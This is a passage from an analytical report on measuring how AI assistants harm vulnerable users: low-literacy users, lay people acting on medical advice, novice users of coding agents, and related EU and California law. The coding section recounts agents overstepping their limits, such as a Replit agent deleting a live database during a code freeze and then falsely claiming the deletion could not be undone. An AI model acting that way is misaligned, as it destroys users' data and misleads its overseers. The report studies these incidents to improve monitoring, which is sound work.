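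The recent evidence on readability is mostly indirect. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared replies from three assistants with those of human therapists. The assistants' answers were significantly longer, used a wider range of words and hedged more, while the therapists' answers were easier to read. This gives some reason to worry about people who struggle to read, but a longer answer can also include an explanation that makes it clearer.

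Simplifying everything also has a drawback. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of misconceptions about money. Arguments pitched below a person's level of financial sophistication corrected their beliefs by about 29 points less than arguments at the right level. An assistant that gave someone simpler reasons because of their spelling could easily be less convincing. But the study measured persuasion, and people can understand an argument and still reject it.

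Answers that are hard to read need a different fix from answers that leave out information. An assistant can shorten its sentences and replace "physician" with "doctor" while keeping the dose, the warning and the next step. If it drops the warning, the readability score improves but the patient is worse off. Anyone who tracks reading level should also track completeness.

### Inferring fluency from text

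Language models can score someone's English from a writing sample, but not very reliably. *Exploiting the English Grammar Profile for L2 grammatical analysis with LLMs* (2026) estimates proficiency from the grammatical constructions that learners attempt, and it worked best when it combined fixed rules with a language model. Accuracy also depends on the prompt. When *Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models* (2025) used a plain prompt in English, the model identified the exact level only 23.3% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing among the six standard levels. Prompts in German and worked examples did better.

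Most writing of this kind comes from learners who are trying to do well, but a message to a chatbot may be eight words long and written without any care. Judged by spelling alone, a surgeon who types "pt w afib on warfrin ok 2 give ibuprfen??" between operations looks like a struggling writer. A novice who pastes in technical terms from a website can look more skilled than they are.

Typing patterns might help to tell experts from beginners. For *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) recorded the keystrokes of 40 students as they asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business. The students rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5. A model that predicted these ratings from the text alone was off by an average of 0.49 levels, and adding the keystrokes reduced this to 0.40. Experts typed technical terms faster and more evenly than beginners.

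The paper reports that this error is 65.7% lower than that of the best earlier method, which was off by 1.16 levels. But the earlier method is a weak baseline, because about half of the questions came from students who rated themselves as novices, and a program that always answered "novice" would be off by only about 0.95. Park and colleagues' system still does much better than that, but it learned from ten labelled examples from the same student, which an assistant would not normally have. Expertise is also not the same as literacy. Inferring traits that users never mentioned already raises privacy problems, and recording how people type is more intrusive than reading what they send.

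Before collecting any of this, a company should decide which harm it wants to measure, because counting the hurried surgeon in the group at risk is only sometimes a mistake. If the assistant gives worse answers to messages that look badly written, the surgeon gets a worse answer too. The group at risk is then everyone whose messages look badly written, and the text itself is the right evidence. The surgeon may be better at noticing that something is missing, but that difference arises after the assistant has answered.

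If the company wants to find people who have difficulty reading its answers, flagging the surgeon really is a mistake. The company would need to know something about the person, and the safest way to find out is to let the person say so. It could offer a setting for plainer language, or a button that rewrites an answer in simpler words, and count how often people use them. The counts would include skilled readers in a hurry, but the company could see which answers and subjects cause trouble without guessing who can read.

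Neither method identifies everyone. Dictation software spells correctly and adds most of the punctuation, so someone who can barely write may look fluent, and there are no keystrokes to suggest otherwise. A friend or a child may type the question for them. Someone who has difficulty writing in English but not in another language may switch to that language, and the English figures then leave them out.

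People who give up are harder still to count, and they can make the figures look better. Suppose 1,000 people with low literacy start using an assistant and ask one question a week each. Half get an unusable answer 40% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for a harm rate of 25%. By the next month, 300 people from the first half and 50 from the second have stopped. The harm rate among the remaining 650 is:

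(200 × 40% + 450 × 10%) / 650 = 125 / 650 = 19%

The harm rate can fall because poorly served users leave, even if no answer has improved. A company could check for this by keeping the first month's users as a fixed group and reporting how many are still active alongside the harm rate. That requires linking accounts over time, and it doesn't show why people left, since some will have solved their problem and had no reason to come back. To learn why, the company would have to talk to former users, and adult literacy classes and English courses would be sensible places to find them.

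## Lay people acting on medical advice

Someone who reads and writes well can still leave out a crucial symptom because they don't know it matters. They may also be unable to tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and stay at home when they should go to hospital. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied these problems through a randomised trial in which 1,298 British adults had to work out what was wrong with an imaginary patient and where to seek care.

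Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, choosing from self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, which cast them as the patient and included irrelevant details. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the NHS's. Each of the four groups completed 600 scenarios.

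### Good answers that never reached the user

The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios without a human in between. The table compares the results with what the models said in conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
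| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the control group named a relevant condition more than 40% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the illness was.

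On average, a relevant condition came up in 95% of cases when the model had the full scenario, in 69% of conversations with participants, and in at most 34.5% of participants' final answers. So about 26 percentage points were lost before the model replied, and at least 34 more between its reply and the participant's answer. Incomplete questions are easier to notice, but the larger loss came after the model replied.

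Some of this second loss may come from the scoring, which required only one correct condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, while participants named only 1.33 on average, so the models had more chances to include a correct one. But participants also chose little better than if they had picked suggestions at random. Of the conditions they named, 38.7% were correct, compared with 34.0% of those the models suggested.

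Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One user explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem, and another recommended the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain.

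The researchers mainly blame the exchange between user and model. This explains why participants failed to identify conditions, but only partly explains why they chose the wrong course of action. A participant who gave the model every fact and followed its advice exactly would still have chosen wrongly 44% of the time. The course of action matters more than naming the illness because it determines how quickly the patient gets treated.

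### Two descriptions of one headache

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a scenario in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours.

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, quotes two participants who described similar symptoms to GPT-4o. One reported a "terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and light that hurt their eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers and rest in a dark, quiet room. The other also had a stiff neck and trouble with light, but said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever". GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room.

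A doctor would ask how quickly the headache started, because a sudden onset is the classic sign of this kind of bleed. Most lay people have no reason to know that. If GPT-4o had asked the first participant this, it would probably have given both participants the same advice.

Still, the first message should have prompted urgent advice. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which GPT-4o mentioned to the second participant. A clinician who read the first conversation could spot this mistake.

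A gallstones case from the trial would be much harder to spot. The participant mentioned severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and a reviewer who saw only the conversation would have little reason to object.

### Newer models and real patients

The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Real patients can feel where it hurts, but they may panic or play down their symptoms. The trial used models from 2024, and OpenAI told the New York Times that it has retired the version tested. It also said that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, though the article doesn't include the baseline rate.

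Asking questions is a large part of a doctor's work. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis.

Recent models don't always ask for missing information when they should. In Afrasyab's tests, which cut off the second half of the user's last message, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 sometimes gave a confident, definitive answer anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 made no substantive mistake of this kind in 50 cases.

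In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave 60 written cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models' advice on how urgently to seek care was acceptable 79% to 84% of the time, depending on the format. On the four clearest emergencies, they recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers to the original exam-style prompt and in 50% of free-text answers, but the free-text answers that fell short all still recommended same-day care.

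Many of the free-text answers also told the patient to seek more urgent care only if some further check or symptom called for it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that chatbots normally work this way and that a single-message test can't score it. But this advice leaves the hardest judgment to the patient. Someone having an asthma attack might have to decide whether they are "too breathless to speak normally", and may be used to feeling that way.

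Evidence from real users gives little reason to assume newer models have solved the problem. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health conversations rose with each ChatGPT generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries studied. The share fell with GPT-5.2, but only in India and Nigeria. People may be bringing harder problems to better models, which would raise the share even if the answers to any given question had improved.

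The most encouraging results come from a system that takes the patient's history itself. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE on 100 real patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised what it had understood so that they could correct it, and then listed possible diagnoses. The final diagnosis was on the list in 90% of cases and in the top three in 75%. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one.

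This suggests that a system can get the necessary facts from a patient, but the study had no comparison group, and the patients were easier to help than the public. They were all adults whose primary language was English, and the clinic had already ruled out emergencies. It also excluded mental-health complaints. Every patient then saw a doctor, who had AMIE's summary, so nobody had to choose from the list alone.

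*SymptomAI* (2026), a much larger experiment with a similar gap, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a symptom checker to test whether instructing it to ask follow-up questions would put the right diagnosis in its top five more often. This addresses the problem of users not giving the model all the relevant facts, but not whether they then pick the right suggestion.

### What expertise protects against

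Doctors are better at judging a model's suggestions, but they can also be misled. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians who work in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

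Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, but gave up their own answer only 35% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. They clearly had some ability to tell good advice from bad, which the lay participants in the British trial could barely do, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

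This ability depended heavily on the citations.

| | Physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Most of the harmful changes therefore involved a source that seemed to support a wrong answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the citations at random. A physician who was already having doubts may have rated a citation more generously. The rise in accuracy is also uncertain, because no comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

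Physicians can use their expertise to form their own answer and compare it with the model's, and those in the study had to write theirs down first. Lay people who ask a chatbot about a rash usually have no answer of their own to compare, and they are less able to notice when a cited passage is about the right disease but doesn't support the advice. Adding citations could therefore make an assistant more convincing to lay people without making it much safer for them.

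Expertise probably helps with missing information, since a doctor with a sudden headache would know to mention that it was sudden. The study doesn't show whether it does, because the physicians worked from complete written cases.

### Recognising a novice in a chat

Most people who ask an assistant about their health are lay people, so a monitor needs to find the ones who are about to act on an answer they can't judge.

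Missing details are an unreliable sign of a lay user. Most participants in the British trial had no medical training, yet only 16 of the 30 first messages were incomplete. A classifier that flagged only incomplete first messages would have missed about half of these users. Bean and colleagues could see what was missing because they knew the full scenario, but a company doesn't know the user's illness. It could have a model list the questions a doctor would ask, then check which ones the user had answered and which the assistant had raised.

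A user who accepts the first answer without challenge may not know enough to object. Du, Paluch and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, observed one patient who asked GPT-4 about long-standing neck pain while a doctor watched. GPT-4 suggested ibuprofen, which the patient thought "seems right", but the doctor objected to taking it constantly. Without the doctor, the conversation would have contained no objection. But experts also stop without arguing when they get a good answer, so the absence of objections doesn't show whether a user is an expert or a lay person. Objecting doesn't prove knowledge either, and the patient noticed that GPT-4 would reverse its advice to suit what the user seemed to want.

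The most useful sign is what people say they will do. A monitor can learn much more from "I'll take two and see how I feel tomorrow" than from a vague first message. Many users leave without stating their plans, so the assistant could ask. Symptomate, a public symptom checker, records what care people intend to seek after getting its advice. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions from 2025 that included this information.

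Asking users what they plan to do would also help with the larger of the two losses in the British trial. If the assistant recommends the emergency department and the user says they plan to wait until Monday, it can explain again why waiting is dangerous. The company can also count how often users' plans differ from the advice, without guessing how much each user knows about medicine.

Consequential requests go well beyond medicine. Stanford's study of Claude conversations found that over half involved delegating consequential tasks, which it defined as work that affects other people or is hard to undo. According to Anthropic, people were most likely to bring such work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. They usually adapted Claude's output before using it, but some understood it better than others.

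This doesn't mean that over half of the conversations involved novices. A lawyer who drafts a contract with Claude is doing consequential work and can probably spot a bad clause, but a tenant who asks for help with the same contract may change the names and leave the bad clause in. Both users have adapted Claude's output, so a monitor would also need to measure whether they can judge it.

### What happens after the last message

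The first headache conversation would look the same whether the user had a migraine and felt better by morning or had a brain bleed and died that night, because in both cases the user stops writing. Companies that rely on users to return and report harm are therefore least likely to learn about the most serious cases.

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor, and of those who asked about mental health, 42% followed up with a professional. Among adults under 30, 21% had asked AI about their physical health and then not followed up, about twice the share among older adults.

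West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults. Of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14% said its information or advice had led them not to see a healthcare provider they otherwise would have seen. West Health converts this to roughly 14 million Americans, which doesn't fit its estimate that just over 66 million have ever used AI for health, since 14% of that is about 9 million.

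Skipping a doctor's visit can be harmless. Someone with a cold may avoid a pointless trip, and 19% of recent users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. In the same survey, 11% said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. That figure excludes people who didn't recognise unsafe advice, such as a user with a brain bleed who follows advice to lie down in a dark room.

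A company could send a follow-up question a few days later to a random sample of users who had agreed to it. The results would depend on who replied. If 2% of those who replied had needed emergency treatment, but such people were half as likely as others to reply, the true share of the sample would be nearly 4%.

Medical records are better evidence. In the AMIE study, researchers read each patient's chart eight weeks after the appointment to find the final diagnosis. They could do this because the patients had consented and attended one clinic. A chatbot company could do the same only for volunteers at a few willing hospitals, and volunteers who already have a doctor would not represent well the people who use a chatbot because they can't get or afford a doctor.

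## Inexperienced users of coding agents

An agent can do harm directly, by deleting a file, sending a payment or publishing private data, without any further decision by the user. Some of this harm is easier to monitor than harm from a chatbot's advice, because an agent's log normally includes the command that deleted the file, while a chat log ends before a patient acts on medical advice.

The log can show that a file was deleted, but not whether it was a scrap or the only copy of someone's thesis. Some harm also happens long after the log was recorded. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) describes vibe coding, in which people, including some with little programming experience, have an agent build a whole application from a description in ordinary language. They can release the application without anyone checking the agent's security decisions. If it leaks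 customers' addresses two months later, the original log may show only that the job finished without errors.

### More automatic approvals, more interruptions

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn off these approval requests for a whole session (full auto-approve), and they can interrupt the agent while it works. A turn is the work the agent does from when it receives a user's message until it next stops.

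| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions of use) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

New users approve more of an agent's actions individually than experienced users do, which suggests more care, but they also interrupt the agent less often, which suggests less. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check each step in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

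That is plausible, but the figures may not describe how a typical beginner changes. The auto-approve data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later. To reach 750 sessions by then, a user had to average about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Interruptions are also an ambiguous sign of oversight. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32%, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already got enough help. Fewer interventions can mean that the agent is better rather than that the user is less attentive. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

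Neither measure captures what people do before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing agents as early as configuration and planning, so someone who restricts the agent's access in advance may have little reason to interrupt it later.

### Knowing the tool and knowing the subject

The number of sessions measures a user's experience with Claude Code but not their knowledge of the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tried to measure that knowledge, using about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude considered how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more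 than Claude corrected them.

By this definition, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and spots the case the script gets wrong.

A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. The figures below compare sessions that had the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of user occupation.

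| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels. Occupation mattered far less. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and everyone else in about 26%. A company that used job titles to identify inexperienced users would therefore miss most of the difference in success, and would put the accountant in the wrong group.

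Some of the expertise gap may come from the method because, as in *Who's in Charge?*, one kind of model rated both the user and the outcome from the same transcript. Users who ask Claude to run tests can earn a higher expertise rating, and passing tests also count as evidence of success. A session that goes badly gives Claude more occasions to correct the user, which may lower the user's rating. Rating expertise from the first message alone would be a cleaner test. The gap in partial success is harder to explain this way because partial success doesn't require hard evidence, but it still depends on the model's judgment.

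A successful session can also do more harm than an abandoned one, since it may produce an application that leaks addresses, while the abandoned session may change nothing.

The study also found that an expert's prompt typically led to 12 actions by the agent, and a novice's to about five. If the turns of new and experienced users differed as much in length, experienced users would interrupt less often per action, even though they interrupt more often per turn. They would interrupt 0.75 times per 100 actions (9% of turns, 12 actions each), and new users would interrupt once (5% of turns, five actions each).

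### Do novices check less?

Inexperienced users seem to check the finished code less than experienced users do. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who vibe code, divided equally into non-developers, novice developers and professionals. All three groups had similar views of the code's strengths and weaknesses, but only non-developers reported never checking it before use, while about 45% of professionals said they always checked it. Less experienced users were also more likely to ask the agent to try again than to debug the code themselves.

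Approving an action is a separate decision, and expertise seems to help less with it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

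Developers who knew of the dangers weren't more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This could be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and grow careless, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The figures are self-reported, and people who know the risks may be more honest about their habits.

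People outside the software industry also approve many actions they never asked for. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass, or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

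One group was asked to approve every action, and approved 40% of the seven actions. A second group saw only the actions that a model passed on to them, and approved 46%. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 67%. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

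Some approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would want. Excluding that call, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%. The experiment shows that a click on "allow" is weak evidence that the user wanted the action. Participants who had to approve everything spent about eight seconds on each decision. Because no real money or files were at stake and Yan had no comparison group of programmers, the experiment can't show that non-programmers are worse at judging these requests.

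*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. It warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so an agent shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

On this evidence, novices check less of what the agent produces, but people who know far more also approve its actions with little scrutiny.

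### Replit's deleted database

Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, knew much more about using coding agents than about programming. In July 2025 he was building an application with an agent from Replit, a platform where users make software by describing it. His company, SaaStr, says the work had taken nine days and more than 100 hours. The company worked without a developer, as it did on the five live applications described in its *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*.

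Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so nothing was supposed to change. After a database query came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion, but he recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025). The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this explanation is generated text, and there is no reason to trust it more than the false statement about recovery.

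Lemkin was paying attention and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But SaaStr admits it had never occurred to the team that the test and live versions shared a single database. Lemkin also seems to have believed that recovery was impossible, although The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature. A professional developer would probably have asked where the test data was stored and kept a separate backup.

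Lemkin was a vigilant user, and he would have looked like one in a count of interruptions or complaints. The destructive command on a live database during a freeze was a more useful signal, and Replit could have detected it without guessing how much Lemkin knew. His repeated warnings were an earlier signal, since a user who has to give the same instruction eleven times is not in control of the agent. After the deletion, Replit could also have checked the agent's statement about rollback against Replit's documentation.

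According to SaaStr, Replit announced separate databases for testing and live use, better rollback and a planning-only mode within 72 hours of the incident. Separate databases protect people who don't know they need them. For the most destructive actions, a safeguard like this is better than trying to identify novices first. Separate counts for novices can then show whether it works for them.

Professionals lose data too. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) retells a developer's account of using Claude Code to test repairs on copies of his files. The first ten tasks went well. On the eleventh, the test area contained 614 folders that were pointers to his working files. The agent followed the pointers while cleaning up and deleted 48,218 of those files, along with the stored history he needed to restore them.

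*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the deletion took just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a user who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost about 5,000 files. A month earlier, another developer lost a whole profile directory during a routine backup (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*). These cases don't show whether novices or professionals lose data more often, because nobody has published the number of tasks each group ran.

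### What to count

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions on its API, the service through which other companies build on Claude, are irreversible. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each, so if the same rate applied there, an irreversible action would occur about once every three sessions. Most would be harmless, such as sending an email that the user asked the agent to send. A monitor should therefore count irreversible actions that the user didn't request.

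| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested irreversible actions | Deletions, payments, messages and disclosures outside the request, per task and per 1,000 actions | Whether a deletion is permanent depends on backups the agent may not see |
| Reversals | Restored files, rollbacks and cancelled payments, per task | Users who don't know they can undo something never appear |
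| Interruptions | Corrections by the user, per 100 actions, without those caused by slowness | The rate falls when the agent improves |
| Unread approvals | Approvals that come faster than anyone could read the request | They vanish when the user turns on auto-approve |

Sessions with auto-approve need their own row. Otherwise the share of unread approvals could fall because users had turned on auto-approve and stopped reading requests altogether.

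Each measure also needs two splits, by sessions of use and by expertise at the task. Suppose the agent takes four unrequested irreversible actions per 1,000 tasks for novices and one for everyone else, however long they have used it. If novices account for 60% of new users' tasks but only 20% of experienced users' tasks, the rates are:

New users: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 per 1,000 tasks

Experienced users: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 per 1,000 tasks

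In this example, practice with the tool makes no difference to harm, but an analyst who split the data only by sessions would conclude that it cuts harm by 43%.

The company already records the number of sessions. It has to infer expertise from the transcript, but the rating applies to the task rather than the person, so the company doesn't need to keep it. Outsiders could help with such counts, since Anthropic has already let METR study Claude Code sessions in aggregate.

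Agents that other companies build are harder to monitor because Anthropic cannot reliably link their separate API requests into one session. It can count these agents' irreversible actions but cannot calculate the rate per task. The companies and developers who run the agents would have to keep those records, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they log or audit what their agents do.

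## Groups that laws require providers to recognise

The companies and researchers in the earlier cases chose for themselves which users to count. Laws in the European Union, California and China now name some groups, and a few provisions require companies to find members of a group or report a number. The laws in all three places protect children, but none names people who use a second language, read with difficulty or are new to a subject.

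| | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | California, SB 243 and SB 1119 | China's interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | People vulnerable because of age, disability, or social or economic situation | Minors, and users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Minors, older people, users in extreme distress or danger, and users who seem dependent |
| Duty to detect | None | Suicidal expressions since January 2026, age from January 2027 | Minors and risks to users' safety |
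| Regular figures | None | Crisis referrals, from July 2027 | User numbers, hours of use and ages, for the regulator |
| General-purpose assistants | Covered | Probably covered | Only if they offer continuing emotional interaction |
| In force | February 2025 | January 2026 (SB 243), January 2027 (SB 1119) | July 2026 |

### The European ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. The ban applies only if the system is meant to materially distort someone's behaviour, or does so, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

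The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain both conditions for the neighbouring ban on manipulation, which uses the same terms. A system materially distorts behaviour when it impairs people's ability to make an informed decision so much that they do something they otherwise wouldn't. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and who suffers it. Harm that is minor for most people can be significant for a child, an older person or someone with a disability.

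A company can break the manipulation ban without meaning to. The Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads them into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water. The company would break the ban, whatever its intentions, if some users would predictably follow the advice and suffer a heart attack and it had not taken suitable precautions.

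The case of Aisha, the 17-year-old recovering from anorexia who got ordinary diet advice, seems close to this, but it would be hard to argue that the assistant exploited her vulnerability, because it knew nothing about her illness and would have told anyone else the same. Persuasion is also likely to be lawful where a system works transparently, allows free and informed consent, and complies with other laws, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Most of the harm in the earlier cases came from unsuitable or incomplete advice, which the ban probably doesn't cover.

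The ban doesn't require companies to look for vulnerable users either. Other parts of the AI Act do require monitoring. Article 72 requires it only for systems classed as high-risk, which a general-purpose assistant normally isn't by itself. Article 55 requires makers of the most capable models to track and report serious incidents, which can include deaths and serious harm to health. A company might therefore have to report that its assistant contributed to a user's death, but neither article requires it to calculate a harm rate for children or people in crisis.

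### What California requires companies to count

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, defines companion chatbots more broadly than its title suggests. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance.

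ChatGPT can help a user with a spreadsheet and then discuss their divorce, so it is unlikely to qualify for that exclusion. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) think the definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do rather than how a company sells it. Their reading is reasonable, but the legal text names no products.

SB 243 requires operators to refer users of any age to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. From July 1, 2027, operators must also report three things each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

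- how many times they issued a crisis referral in the preceding calendar year
- their protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation
- their protocols for preventing the chatbot from producing responses about suicidal ideation or actions

Only the first is a number. The first report, due in 2027, will cover referrals made in 2026, so companies should already have been counting them. The office will publish the data.

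The number of referrals a company shows is a poor measure of how well it detects people in crisis. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 conversations in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The first company shows a referral in 900 of these conversations and in 100 others. The second shows a referral in 400 of them and in 600 others. Both report 1,000 referrals, but the first company missed 100 conversations in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts, and the second missed 600.

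Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which the law firm ZwillGen takes to mean that simple keyword filters won't be enough. But operators don't have to report what those methods find. The report may contain only the three listed items, so a company that wanted to publish how many referrals went to minors would have to do so separately.

### From known minors to every user

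When an operator "knows" a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires it to tell the user they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. These rules are in force as of December 2026 but will soon stop applying.

In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes the three duties and requires operators to either determine each user's age or protect all users as if they were children.

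The deletion takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new protections start on July 1. In the six months between, operators will have to establish users' ages, but these two laws will require very little special treatment for users they identify as children. The crisis referrals for all users will continue.

From July, an operator that allows child users must by default limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day. It must also turn off memory of earlier conversations, though some exceptions are possible from age 16. Information needed for a child's safety doesn't count as memory, so an operator could still keep notes about earlier signs of self-harm.

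If the operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to themselves, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators would have to alert parents, but the law lets them choose the crisis line instead.

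Operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and large operators need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies must publish a high-level summary of the audit, but the law doesn't require the summary to include the share of minors the company fails to recognise or how often those minors get a bad response.

### China's final rules

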